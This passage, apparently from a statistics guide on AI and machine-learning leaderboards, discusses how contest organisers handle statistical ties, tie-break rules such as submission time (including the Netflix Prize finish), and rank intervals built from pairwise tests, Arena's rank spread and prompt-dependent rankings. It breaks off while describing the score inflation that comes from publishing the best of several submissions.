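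A threshold of 3 is still defensible for awarding a prize. If the organiser knows nothing else about two submissions, the one that wins 75% of the resamples is more likely to be better, and declaring a tie lets a second measure that may be less relevant decide the winner. A low threshold gives more weight to the main score, so a higher one suits a challenge whose second measure is nearly as important. The team with the best main score can lose even under the low threshold. *Definition of "top teams" and manuscript authorship* describes a challenge on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which Li's team had the best main score, but the organisers treated every team with a K of 3 or less as tied and chose the winner by another measure.

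Another participant in the mammography discussion pointed out that a submission could tie with the leader while a higher-scoring one did not. Suppose the leader gets 72.0% on 500 questions. B gets 71.0% and gives nearly the same answers as the leader, but the leader alone is right on 8 questions and B alone on 3. C gets 70.8% and differs from the leader much more often, with the leader alone right on 53 questions and C alone on 47. K is well above 3 for B and below 3 for C, so only C ties with the leader. The evidence that the leader is better is stronger in B's case, but it would be hard to justify letting C into the tie-break and leaving B out. An organiser could solve this by also including every submission that scores higher than a tied one.

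K also depends on how the organisers resample. The gene challenge scored methods against 104 genetic studies. Its organisers drew 1,000 subsets of 76 studies, without repeating a study within a subset, because counting the same study twice would not have changed a score. These subsets resemble each other more than bootstrap samples do. For a score that is a simple average, the gap between two submissions would vary only about 60% as much as in a bootstrap, so a threshold of 3 would separate them on even weaker evidence.

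The organisers of an immunotherapy challenge also used ties to exclude models that did not clearly beat a simple baseline. In two of the three parts, the team with the highest score could not win because its K against a baseline that used the number of mutations in a tumour was below 3. Eduati, whose team had the highest score in one of those parts, objected that the published rules made the top team the reference for ties and mentioned the comparison with baselines only as a possibility.

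The excluded teams scored higher than the eventual winners, but their scores varied so widely between resamples that they tied with the baseline, while the winners' steadier scores beat it. Requiring a winner to beat a baseline is reasonable, but contestants can prepare for such a rule only if they know the baseline and the threshold before they submit. More recent challenges still compare teams with a baseline. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* reports a K for each team's best model against both the top model and the baseline.

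## Breaking a tie

An organiser needs to break a tie only when something indivisible, such as a contract or a single invitation, depends on the order. A tie-break rule orders the tied systems by something other than the main score. Some rules use extra evidence about which system is better, while others use facts unrelated to quality. Contestants usually know the rule in advance, so it also affects how they compete.

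### Earliest submission

Kaggle breaks exact ties by submission time. According to a guide to Kaggle competitions on Aralia's website, "the team that submitted earlier will win". Exact ties are common on small tests. If two teams each have a 68% chance of solving any problem on a 50-problem test, they will tie about 9% of the time.

ARC Prize, a yearly Kaggle contest on abstract puzzles that people can solve without training, uses the same rule for its paper awards. In a tie, according to ARC Prize (2025), "the paper that was entered first to the competition will be the winner". Judges mark each paper from 0 to 5 on six criteria. With whole marks, only 31 totals are possible, so some of the 90 papers entered in 2025 had to tie. First prize was $50,000 and second prize $20,000, so if two papers had tied for first place, the one entered earlier would have won $30,000 more. The rule also appears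 on ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* page for 2026.

The best-known case is the Netflix Prize, announced in October 2006, which offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, at least 10% more accurately than Netflix's own software. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. To qualify, a team had to reach 0.8572 or lower on a hidden test set of about 1.4 million ratings. A separate "quiz" set of about the same size supplied the scores on the public leaderboard. The contest rules (Netflix, 2006) rounded errors to four decimals. In a tie, "the submission received earliest by the Site will be judged first". The judges would check that team's code and turn to the next team only if the first one failed.

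On 26 June 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the target on the public board, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Several rivals merged into a group of about 30 people called The Ensemble. Sill, a member of that group, describes the finish in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010). The Ensemble kept its progress secret until the day before the deadline, then took the public lead with a quiz error of 0.8554. With 20 minutes left, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos matched that score. In the final minutes, The Ensemble submitted a new blend of its models and retook the lead with 0.8553.

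Both teams scored 0.8567 on the test set, which decided the prize. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had submitted 20 minutes earlier, so it won the whole $1 million. Sill and his teammates, who still held first place on the public board, learned of the tie only at the press conference on 21 September. Soon after the deadline, Yehuda Koren of the winning team had written that it had "a better test score than the Ensemble" (The New York Times, *Netflix Challenge Ends, But Winner Is in Doubt*, 2009), but its score was better only beyond the fourth decimal.

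*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) gives unrounded test errors of 0.856704 for the winners and 0.856714 for The Ensemble, so using more decimals would have produced the same winner. But if the two teams' predictions typically differed by 0.05 stars, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.00004, four times the gap. The Ensemble's lead on the quiz set was probably larger, at roughly 0.0001. If Netflix had ranked the teams on both sets together, The Ensemble would almost certainly have come first, although both teams had used the quiz scores to tune their systems.

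AIcrowd, another contest platform, hosted a challenge on detecting Alzheimer's disease in which submission time could affect the ranking much more often. It ranked entries by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability an entry gave to the correct diagnosis. Lower scores are better. The organisers rounded log-loss to three decimals and broke ties by submission time, so an entry at 0.6066 could lose to an earlier one at 0.6074. At one point, only about 0.001 separated first place from fourth. Contestants objected that the ranking would reflect when they had built their systems rather than how good the systems were.

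In *Question about ranking*, a discussion on AIcrowd's forum about a contest with the same rule, the staff defended the rule by saying that they saw no value in differences beyond the third decimal and wanted a clear way to settle ties. The contestant who had asked replied that model performance would still be a better basis than "random external factors", but accepted the result because the rule had been public from the start.

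The staff are probably right that the fourth decimal is mostly noise. If per-patient log-loss has a standard deviation of 0.5, a test with 10,000 patients has a standard error of 0.005, five times the rounding step. Even so, the system with a tiny lead is the better of the two slightly more than half the time. Submission time is better than chance only if better teams tend to finish earlier, so the contestant's proposal is a better guide to quality.

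The time rule also takes no extra work and settles ties without leaving judges anything to argue about. It protects contestants who share their code during the contest, because someone who submits an exact copy on the last day will rank below the original. This protection is weak with unrounded scores, since a copier who changes a few borderline answers may well land just above the original. Rounding makes it stronger, because small changes usually leave the copy with the same rounded score.

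But the rule also gives a team a reason to submit quickly instead of checking its work, and it puts people who join late at a disadvantage. The organisers must also decide which submission's time counts. Suppose a team enters 0.6074 in May and improves to 0.6066 in June. If the June date replaces the May one, the team can lose a place by improving, so it should keep the time at which it first reached the rounded score. The Alzheimer's board showed the date of each contestant's last submission, not their best one, so contestants could not check the order themselves.

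ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page for 2026 offers a $150,000 bonus to the first eligible solution that scores at least 85%, so a system that reaches 85% on Monday would beat one that reaches 95% on Tuesday. The rule suits a sponsor who wants a milestone reached soon, but it does not identify the best system.

### A second measure

The DREAM Challenges use only a second measure to rank the leader and the submissions statistically tied with it. If six teams tie, the main score only determines which six are eligible, so the team with the best main score can lose, as in the multiple myeloma challenge.

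A second measure is most useful when its errors are independent of those in the first. Suppose both measures estimate the same ability equally well, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The standard error of their average is then

√((1 + ρ)/2)

times the standard error of either one. If ρ is 0, the average has a 29% smaller error. If ρ is 0.9, the reduction is only about 3%. Accuracy and F-measure computed from the same answers share most of their luck, so a system that was lucky on one was probably lucky on the other. Data from a different hospital would be much more informative.

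Organisers also need to choose the measure before they see any results. If two systems are equally good and the organisers can choose among five unrelated measures, the chance that at least one measure favours a particular system is 31 in 32.

Finally, the tie-breaking measure should be something users value. Clinics that screen for cancer might care how many cancers a system finds at a given rate of false alarms, so if two systems have equal main scores, the one that finds more is the better choice for them. If users care about the second measure almost as much as the first, a weighted average is better than a tie-break, because it lets a large advantage on one measure offset a small disadvantage on the other.

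Judges can also break ties. The rules of a challenge run by Bias Variance Labs let the organisers pick the winner of a tie "based on the proposed solution". Judges can reward an original method that no score would capture, but contestants can't tell in advance what will count, and the losers have little way to check the decision.

### Running time and cost

The SIGMOD 2020 contest rounded scores to two decimals and ordered tied teams by running time. In the discussion with Wendi about two teams tied for fifth place, the organisers said they would reproduce both results and put the faster program fifth.

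Suppose team X scores 0.994 and takes 62 seconds, while Y scores 0.986 and takes 61. Both scores round to 0.99, so Y wins by one second, even though the same program's running time can easily vary by that much between runs. X would also do better to simplify its program for speed until its score was just above 0.985. Within a rounding step, any gain in speed outweighs any loss of accuracy, but a tiny gain in accuracy that crosses into the next step outweighs any loss of speed, and few users would weigh the two this way.

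An organiser can reduce the problem by timing each program several times and ignoring differences below, say, 20%. Running time and cost are still reasonable tie-breakers when the differences are large, since a user would prefer a program that was ten times as fast with the same accuracy.

ARC Prize treats cost as a limit instead of a tie-break, so a system within the limit does not rank higher for being slightly cheaper. In its 2025 contest, teams could use about $50 worth of computing, and the grand prize required 85% accuracy at about $2.50 per task. The 2026 version again requires 85% within Kaggle's limits. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest, lists the top result as 24% at $0.20 per task.

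A board that has the cost and score of every system can plot one against the other. One system is clearly worse than another if it costs more and scores no higher. Removing the systems that are clearly worse than another leaves a frontier, along which a higher score always costs more. Readers can choose a point that fits their budget, and the board doesn't have to decide how many dollars a percentage point is worth. Small chance differences can still put a system on or off the frontier, so the plot needs error bars.

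### Fewer submissions or a fresh test

Another rule breaks a tie in favor of the team that made fewer submissions. That team probably has the better system, because keeping the best of more attempts inflates a score more. Keeping the best of 20 equally good versions can inflate a score on a 500-question test by about 3.8 points, compared with about 1.2 points for the best of two.

The argument is much weaker when the final score comes from a private test set, because the team could not pick its luckiest result there. The rule also discourages useful experiments, and a team can get around it by submitting through other people's accounts. When teams merge, the organisers must also decide whether to add together the earlier attempts of all the members, such as the 30 in The Ensemble.

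A fresh test gives the most relevant evidence, but someone has to write new questions and run the systems again. Suppose two systems answer 500 new questions, and on about 10% of them exactly one system is right. If the better system has a true lead of 2 points, it will score higher about 92% of the time. With a true lead of half a point, it will do so about 64% of the time, and if the two are equally good, chance alone decides which scores higher. Contestants must hand over their finished systems before the organisers write the new questions, or they could use the extra time to improve them.

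If neither team could tune its system to the original questions, the organisers should add the two sets of results together. Using only the new results would throw away half the evidence.

### Shared places and random draws

Tied contestants can also share the place and split the money. The usual method is to add up the prizes for the places they occupy and divide the total equally. The top three progress prizes in the 2026 ARC contest are $75,000, $50,000 and $40,000. Two teams tied for first would get $62,500 each, and the next team would be third. In the Netflix Prize, an equal split of the single prize would have given each tied team $500,000.

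Sharing prize money among tied entries makes luck less important, but it can reward duplicate entries. If one of the two teams tied for first entered a copy of its system under another name, three entries would share $165,000, and that team would receive $110,000 instead of $62,500. The organisers therefore have to check for entries that give nearly identical answers.

The 2025 ARC grand prize used another form of sharing, in which up to five of the top teams that passed 85% would divide $700,000. No team came close, so nobody received a share. If two teams had qualified, the organisers would not have needed to decide which was better, though a tie for fifth place would have raised the problem again. In the same contest, third, fourth and fifth place on the score table each paid $5,000, so a tie among those teams could not cost anyone money.

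When a prize can't be divided, a random draw treats equally good systems fairly. A draw doesn't measure quality, but submission time mostly doesn't either, and a draw gives nobody a reason to rush. However, an exact copy of another team's work has the same chance of winning as the original. Organisers can make a draw easy to check by announcing in advance how they will turn a public number, such as a future lottery result, into an order. If the prize money can be split, most contestants would probably prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of winning it all.

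### One tie under several rules

Suppose three systems, P, Q and R, answer the same 500 questions, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the gap between any two scores is then about 1.4 points. P leads R by only 0.8, so all three are tied. The organisers can choose any of six rules:

| Tie-break rule | P | Q | R | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
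| Higher unrounded score | 72.4% | 72.0% | 71.6% | P, Q, R |
| Earlier submission | 17 May | 30 May | 3 May | R, P, Q |
| More answers with a correct citation | 81% | 88% | 85% | Q, R, P |
| Lower cost per 100 questions | $6.00 | $1.95 | $1.90 | R, Q, P |
| Fewer submissions | 11 | 4 | 26 | Q, P, R |
| Higher score after 500 more questions | 71.7% | 70.9% | 71.2% | P, R, Q |

Each rule gives a different order, and each system wins under two of them. Drawing lots would produce one of the same six orders at random. If the three systems shared first place in the 2026 ARC contest, each would get $55,000.

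Most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. Even after 1,000 questions, P leads Q by 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.0. R costs five cents less than Q per 100 questions, which would save a user with a million questions a month $500 on a bill of $19,500. Knowing that R's developer finished first in early May doesn't help someone choose a system.

However, P has two clear disadvantages. It costs about three times as much as the others, and its citation rate is 7 points below Q's, a gap of about three standard errors. If users care about either, an organiser could reasonably rank P third even though it has the highest score. The organiser would still have no good reason to separate Q and R, whose citation rates differ by only 1.4 standard errors. A tie-break can therefore separate some systems and leave others tied.

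### When to leave a tie unbroken

A public leaderboard with no prize usually has no reason to break a tie. It can give the tied systems the same rank, but it still has to list them in some order. Alphabetical order would favour developers who pick names near the start of the alphabet, so a random order that changes with each visit is fairer.

The organisers should also leave a tie unbroken when the only available criteria don't matter to users. Otherwise, a company that wins first place by submitting 20 minutes earlier can advertise it just as prominently as one that wins by 10 points. If the tie exists only because the test was too small, the board can mark the order as undecided until more results arrive.

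Ties at a cutoff are often the easiest to leave unbroken. If a contest invites five finalists and two teams tie for fifth place, inviting six adds little work, and neither team loses its chance because of a rule unrelated to the quality of its work.

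## Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

A leaderboard that doesn't break ties still has to show something in its rank column. The table applies four ranking rules to a hypothetical voting leaderboard that lists five systems with 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank by upper bound | Place by lower bound | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1510 ± 6 | 1504–1516 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
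| B | 1505 ± 15 | 1490–1520 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1–4 |
| C | 1496 ± 4 | 1492–1500 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| D | 1485 ± 6 | 1479–1491 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3–4 |
| E | 1470 ± 5 | 1465–1475 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B is the least measured system. Its margin corresponds to about 2,000 votes, against nearly 13,000 for A and 29,000 for C.

### Ranking by the upper or lower bound

The upper-bound rule counts the systems whose intervals lie entirely above a given system's interval, and adds one. Only A's interval starts above C's upper end of 1500, so C ranks second, although two systems share first place. The rule gives each system the best rank that the intervals allow, which helps the systems with the fewest votes most. It also helps systems with nearby scores. D ranks third only because B's wide interval extends down to 1490, one point below D's upper end. If B's margin were ±6, D would be fourth.

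Arena used this rule until recently. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the Arena board from 25 June 2025, labels its first column "Rank(UB)" and shows four of the first six models tied for third place. One of the four, rated 1422 with an upper bound of 1426, tied with a model rated 1428 because the higher-rated model's lower bound was 1425.

Arena still used shared ranks on 23 July 2025, when it warned that its new, wider intervals would produce more ties. Another copy, Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), shows that by 11 February 2026 every model had its own rank and a separate rank spread. The switch probably came by early January, since LMArena's blog index lists a post called "LMArena's Ranking Method" just below one dated 6 January 2026.

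By contrast, TTS Arena, a voting board for software that reads text aloud, displays the rating but sorts by the lower end of the interval. TTS Arena's *Ranking* explains that a model "has to be both good and well-tested to rank highly". In the example, this rule moves B from second place to third, below a system whose rating is 9 points lower.

The two rules err in opposite directions. In the earlier example, ten established models have 20,000 votes each, ten newcomers have 1,000 each, and all 20 are equally good. A newcomer almost always has the highest rating. Sorting by lower bound puts a newcomer first only a little more than one time in four, although newcomers are half the field. The upper-bound rule does best here, because nearly all 20 models would usually share first place. But if one newcomer were truly 20 points worse than the rest, it would still share first place a little more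 than half the time.

Sorting by lower bound also makes good new systems take longer to reach the top. If a new model is truly 10 points better than a leader whose margin is ±7, it needs about 1,600 votes before its lower bound can be expected to pass the leader's.

Ranking by the lower bound of the rating helps a buyer avoid a bad choice, and ranking by the upper bound helps an organiser decide which systems to test further. A public list is more naturally ordered by the rating itself, as long as the board sets a sensible minimum sample and shows the uncertainty beside each rank.

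### Arena's rank spread

Arena now prints a rank spread beside each model's raw rank. It defines the two ends of the spread as

best rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower bound is above M's upper bound,

worst rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose upper bound is above M's lower bound.

The best rank is the old upper-bound rank renamed. The worst rank is new and shows how far a poorly measured model could fall. On the February copy, four models had spreads starting at 4. They would all have shared fourth place under the old rule, but they now have raw ranks 4 to 7.

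Read literally, the second formula mistakenly counts the model itself, because a model's upper bound is always above its own lower bound. E would then have a worst rank of 6 on a board of five. Arena's published boards show that it counts only the other models. In February, Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1486 ± 4 and a spread of 3–3. Two models had intervals entirely above its own, and the next model's interval ended at 1479, so Gemini 3 Pro's worst rank would have been 4 if it had counted itself. Arena-Rank, the package LMArena released as the code behind its boards, estimates the ratings and intervals. The example on LMArena's package page prints both, but no rank spread.

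Arena's help page from March 2026 describes the spread as the "range of possible ranks" (Arena (2026)). That is a little too strong, because a 95% interval can miss the true score, so a spread built from such intervals can miss the true rank.

A bigger problem is that Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even when their intervals don't. In the example, A's spread is 1–2 and C's is 2–3, so they count as tied, although A's interval starts at 1504 and C's ends at 1500. A could be second if B is best, and C could be second if B is worse than C, but A and C can't both be second. C and D also count as tied because both spreads include third place, but their intervals don't overlap either. A board should compare two models directly to decide whether to report them as tied.

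### Building rank intervals from pairwise tests

Statisticians build rank intervals from direct comparisons. A system's rank is one more than the number of systems better than it, so evidence about who beats whom puts limits on the rank. Neuhof and Benjamini describe the procedure in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. To find a 95% interval for B's rank, an organiser takes these steps:

1. For each rival, run a one-sided test of whether B is better than that rival. If the errors in the ratings are independent, the p-values are 0.000007 for E, 0.0076 for D, 0.13 for C and 0.73 for A.
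2. Apply Holm's correction at 2.5%, half of the allowed error. With four tests, the thresholds are 0.00625, 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025. The results for E and D pass, the one for C fails, and the procedure stops.
3. Subtract the number of passes from the number of systems. B is better than two of the five systems, so its worst rank is 5 − 2 = 3.
4. Test in the same way, with the other 2.5%, which rivals are better than B. The smallest p-value is 0.27, for A, so none passes and B's best rank is 1.

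B's rank interval is therefore 1–3, while its rank spread is 1–4. The spread allows D to be ahead of B because their score intervals overlap by one point. But B's 20-point lead over D has a standard error of 8.2, so the difference is significant.

These steps give an interval that should contain B's rank at least 95% of the time, but they don't guarantee that all five intervals are right at once. If a board printed 15 such intervals, each right exactly 95% of the time and independent of the others, all 15 would be right only 46% of the time.

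To cover every rank at once, the organiser puts all the tests into a single family. Five systems give 20 one-sided tests, and Holm's correction now applies the full 5% across all of them. Seven tests pass. The eighth smallest p-value, 0.0076 for B against D, exceeds its threshold of 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so the procedure stops there.

| System | Rank spread | Interval for this system's rank alone | Intervals for all five ranks at once |
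|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| B | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| C | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| D | 3–4 | 4 | 3–4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A developer who cares only about its own model can use the interval for that model's rank. A reader who picks the best-looking model from the table needs intervals that hold for all ranks at once, because chance variation in the scores also affects which model looks best. The operators of a public leaderboard don't know which row readers will pick, so they should normally print these wider intervals.

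Testing the pairs also gives shorter rank intervals than starting from each system's own confidence interval. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) credits this point to Mogstad and colleagues, who studied how to rank neighbourhoods by social mobility and countries by school results. They showed in 2024 that rank intervals built from separate confidence intervals can be far too wide.

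The effect shows up even with five systems. An organiser who wants all five confidence intervals to be right at once could raise the confidence level of each from 95% to 99%, which would widen the rank spreads of C and D to 2–4. The pairwise tests give the same guarantee with narrower rank intervals, 2–3 for C and 3–4 for D.

### How close the rank spread comes

Arena's rank spread uses ordinary 95% intervals, so it has no such guarantee, but it often matches the tests' results. Neuhof and Benjamini compared the two on Arena's public set of about 140,000 votes, for the 45 models with more than 2,000 votes each, using the version of their method that covers one model's rank at a time. Their intervals were identical to the rank spreads for 23 models, wider for 21 (mostly by one or two places at either end), and narrower for the last-place model.

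The rank spread has two errors that partly cancel. Requiring that 95% intervals not overlap is too strict for a single pair. If the standard errors are equal, this means requiring a one-sided p-value of 0.003, when 0.025 would be enough. But the rank spread doesn't correct for the number of rivals. With 44 rivals, Holm's first threshold is 0.0006, and it rises to 0.003 only when about nine tests remain.

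For a model in the middle of the board, more than nine tests always remain, because the 20 or so rivals on the other side of it never pass the test. This makes the corrected tests stricter than the rank spread. Of the 22 models whose intervals differed, 19 were between 11th and 35th place. Boards with many closely matched models in the middle would therefore benefit most from replacing the rank spread with a tested interval.

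The same data show why readers should prefer a range to the raw rank. OpenAI's o3 was second among the 45 models, but fourth in the example on LMArena's package page, which uses the same votes. Two models with margins of error of about ±15 points ranked above it there. They are missing from the list of 45, probably because they had too few votes. Based on the intervals, o3's best possible rank was second in both lists.

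### Why bootstrapping misses ties

Many organisers would find it simpler to bootstrap the ranks. They would resample the test data a thousand times, rank the systems each time, and report the middle 95% of each system's ranks. This works well if the true scores are clearly different, but not if some are equal.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested both methods on simulated boards of 10 or 30 systems with known true scores. They aimed for intervals that would be right 90 to 98% of the time.

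| Share of intervals that contained the true rank | No ties in the true scores | Some systems truly tied |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 98% | 66% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 99.9% | 98% |

When systems are equally good, their true rank is a range. If ten systems tie, each has a true rank range of 1 to 10, and an interval is correct only if it includes all ten places. The bootstrap treats the published scores as the true ones, so a system that came first by luck carries that advantage into every resample. Its ranks will typically run from 1 to about 7, and its interval will wrongly exclude the last three places.

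Near-ties cause much the same trouble as exact ties, which almost never occur between real systems. If the true scores of ten systems differ by a tiny amount, the system on top could truly rank anywhere in the group, but the bootstrap still makes it look unlikely to be near the bottom. According to Avelar Menendez and colleagues, Mogstad's group also found cases in which bootstrap rank intervals fail.

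The tested intervals have a drawback too, because they are wider than they need to be. They were right at least 98% of the time, which is usually above the target. Holm's correction allows for any pattern of correlation between the tests. Neuhof and Benjamini say that resampling the data after removing the differences between the systems' averages usually gives narrower intervals that are still valid if the sample is large enough. Holm's correction is safer with small samples.

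### Choosing the sampling unit

A rank interval, like a paired test, depends on what the organiser treats as a sample. In the comparison of 15 models on MMLU, the rank intervals were one place wide when each answer counted as a sample and wider when each of the 57 subjects did.

Neuhof and Benjamini also treated the 100 wordings of the prompt as the samples. As with separate answers, there was almost no overlap between models. That could have been because there were more wordings than subjects, so they repeated the analysis with only 57 randomly chosen wordings, and the ranks were still consistent. A model's rank on MMLU therefore depends much more on which subjects the test includes than on how the questions are phrased.

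The choice decides what the interval is about:

| Sample | What the rank interval covers |
|---|---|
| Each answer | The order on this set of subjects, questions and wordings |
| Each wording | The order if someone rephrased the same questions |
| Each subject | The order on a new set of subjects of the same kind |

Treating subjects as the sampling unit usually suits a leaderboard's readers best, but it gives a much smaller sample than treating questions as the unit. An organiser with only six subjects would get very wide intervals, and would do better to add subjects than questions.

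Within a single subject, the questions become the natural unit of analysis. Neuhof and Benjamini could separate several groups of models on clinical knowledge, but on virology the rank intervals showed almost no difference among the 15 models. They then tried leaving out the 27 of 57 subjects where, as in virology, 14 or all 15 models could have been in the top three. Because they used the scores to choose the subjects, they allocated 30% of the allowed error to that choice and 70% to the final ranking.

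The correction keeps the intervals valid for the 30 remaining subjects, but the ranking now covers only those subjects. If models are equally good in nearly half of the subjects, that is useful to know, and a ranking on the other half exaggerates the differences most users would notice. A leaderboard that filters its tests this way should report how many it dropped and why.

### Predicting the rank on a new task

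A rank interval for the average score doesn't tell a user how a model will rank on a particular new task. Suppose a model is first on half of the tasks and tenth on the other half. With enough data its average rank becomes certain, but it could still come first or tenth on the next task. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore propose a prediction interval, a range of places that should contain the model's rank on a new task.

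The method starts with the model's rank interval on every task. It sorts the best ranks from all tasks, sorts the worst ranks separately, and takes one value from each list. TabArena has 51 datasets, each counted as a task. With an allowed error of 25% at each end, the prediction interval runs from the 13th smallest of the best ranks to the 39th smallest of the worst ranks.

If the tasks are random draws from one large pool, the new task's best rank is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 51 others. The chance that it is below the 13th smallest is at most 13/52, or 25%. By the same argument, the chance of a miss at the other end is also at most 25%. The new task's own rank interval can also be wrong 5% of the time, so the prediction interval is guaranteed to succeed at least 100 − 25 − 25 − 5 = 45% of the time.

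That figure is low, and readers used to 95% intervals could easily misread the plots. A stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. With 51 datasets, a 90% guarantee would need an interval running from a model's best rank on any dataset to its worst. With fewer than 39 datasets, the method can't guarantee 90% without giving some models an interval that covers every rank on the leaderboard.

In simulations, the intervals did better than the guaranteed minimum. In one setting with 10 models, 20 tasks and a moderate amount of noise, intervals that allowed a 50% error across tasks still contained the true rank on 79% of new tasks. Their average width was a little over four places. Taking the full range over all the tasks raised coverage to 98% but widened the intervals to more than seven places. With 60 tasks instead of 20, the prediction intervals kept about the same width, while the full range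 widened further. More tasks don't shrink a prediction interval because the models' ranks really do differ from task to task.

On TabArena, the prediction intervals led to a different assessment than the board's ratings for some of the 44 methods compared. For example, the ratings put a tuned version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar examples, above five other methods. But its ranks on individual datasets were consistently among the worst, as were those of the method's other versions, so it will probably do badly on a new dataset.

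Two methods can also have the same prediction interval for different reasons, as CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and RealMLP, a neural network, did. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most of the datasets. RealMLP's rank was precise on some datasets and uncertain on others, and it varied more across datasets. RealMLP had narrower intervals on regression, where the answer is a number, and CatBoost had narrower ones on problems with several classes. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that RealMLP would probably beat CatBoost on a new regression dataset. But a narrow interval only means that the rank is measured precisely, so their conclusion also requires RealMLP to have ranked higher than CatBoost on regression.

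The guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same pool as the old ones, so a company with unusual data can't rely on it. The method also needs a result for every model on every task, which makes it unsuitable for leaderboards with many missing results.

### Ranks that depend on the prompt

On a voting board, the tasks are the visitors' requests, and a model's rank can change with the kind of request. Avelar Menendez and colleagues add this to the Bradley–Terry model. Each model i has a strength that depends on a list of features x of the prompt:

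θ_i(x) = β₀ᵢ + x · βᵢ.

β₀ᵢ is the model's general strength, and βᵢ is how much each feature adds to or subtracts from it. If the only feature is whether a prompt involves code, a model with a general strength of 0.2 and a code effect of 0.3 has a strength of 0.5 on code and 0.2 on everything else. The software estimates all the numbers together and compares the strengths of each pair of models for a chosen x. It then counts the significant differences to get a rank interval for that kind of prompt.

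The researchers applied the method to ten models from the same set of 140,000 Arena votes. Arena had labelled the prompts with ten tags such as code, maths and creativity, and one prompt could have several. The table gives the estimated ranks of five of the models for prompts with a single tag, and the 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
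| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 (1–6) | 5 (2–9) | 2 (2–9) | 5 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the intervals are so wide that the differences between the columns could be noise, but a few are narrow enough to suggest differences that a single overall ranking hides. Qwen-Max was in the top four on code and in the bottom five on prompts tagged for specificity. The contrast was sharper for combinations of tags. On complex coding prompts, Qwen-Max ranked second, with an interval of 1–3, and Grok-4 ranked last. On creative prompts, Grok-4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ninth, with an interval of 4–10.

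There are reasons to treat the sharpest results with some caution. Each interval covers only one rank, and ten models with ten tags give 100 intervals, so about five could be wrong even if the method works perfectly. Picking out the most striking row requires intervals that cover all ranks at once. The researchers also split long conversations into separate votes and treated these as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. The formula adds up the effects of the tags, so it can't represent a model that is good at code and maths but bad at problems that combine them.

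Neuhof and Benjamini had the same data but decided not to treat the tags as separate tasks, because their method needs distinct tasks and the categories overlap. The Bradley–Terry formula can handle overlapping tags, but it assumes that the effects are additive.

The researchers also compared five models at different prompt lengths, using an older set of about 55,000 Arena votes and building intervals for all five ranks at once. For the shortest prompts, the interval for GPT-4-1106 contained only first place, and the interval for Vicuna-7b, a small open model, contained only last place. The intervals widened as the prompts grew. Beyond 1,127 tokens, or very roughly 850 words, every model had an interval of 1–5.

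The formula fits each model's strength as a straight line against prompt length, so any error in the slope causes an error in estimated strength that grows in proportion to length. No two slopes differed significantly, so for long enough prompts the method could no longer distinguish the models. This doesn't mean that Vicuna-7b is as good as GPT-4 on long prompts. To rank models on long documents, a board has to collect votes on long documents.

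A simpler way to show that ranks depend on the prompt is to publish a separate board for each kind of request, as Arena does for occupations and expert-level prompts. Separate boards require no assumption about how the effects combine, but each has less data. According to Arena, expert prompts were 5.5% of the total in November 2025. If a model's votes follow that share, its margin is about four times as wide on the expert board, so ±5 points becomes about ±21. The formula with prompt features uses the votes more efficiently, because every vote helps to estimate the general strengths. An organiser could use it for small categories and publish separate boards for large ones.

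## Limiting the advantage of repeated submissions

A rank interval is calculated as if each published score were a single measurement. A developer who tests ten versions of a system and publishes only the best result gets a score that is too high on average, and the published margin of error doesn't account for this.

### How much the best of several tries gains

Suppose a developer tests k equally good entries, and chance moves each score away from the true score with the same standard error. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one entry's error is below z standard errors. The best entry's error is below z only if all k errors are, so if the errors are independent, that probability is Φ(z)^k. Averaging over this distribution gives

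expected bonus = standard error × e_k,

where e_k is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two entries, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27. A voting board's standard error is about 11 rating points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good entries | Expected bonus at 1,000 votes each | Expected bonus at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
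| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The bonus from repeated submissions is smaller when the entries' errors are correlated, as it is for models that answer the same questions. If the correlation is ρ, the bonus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

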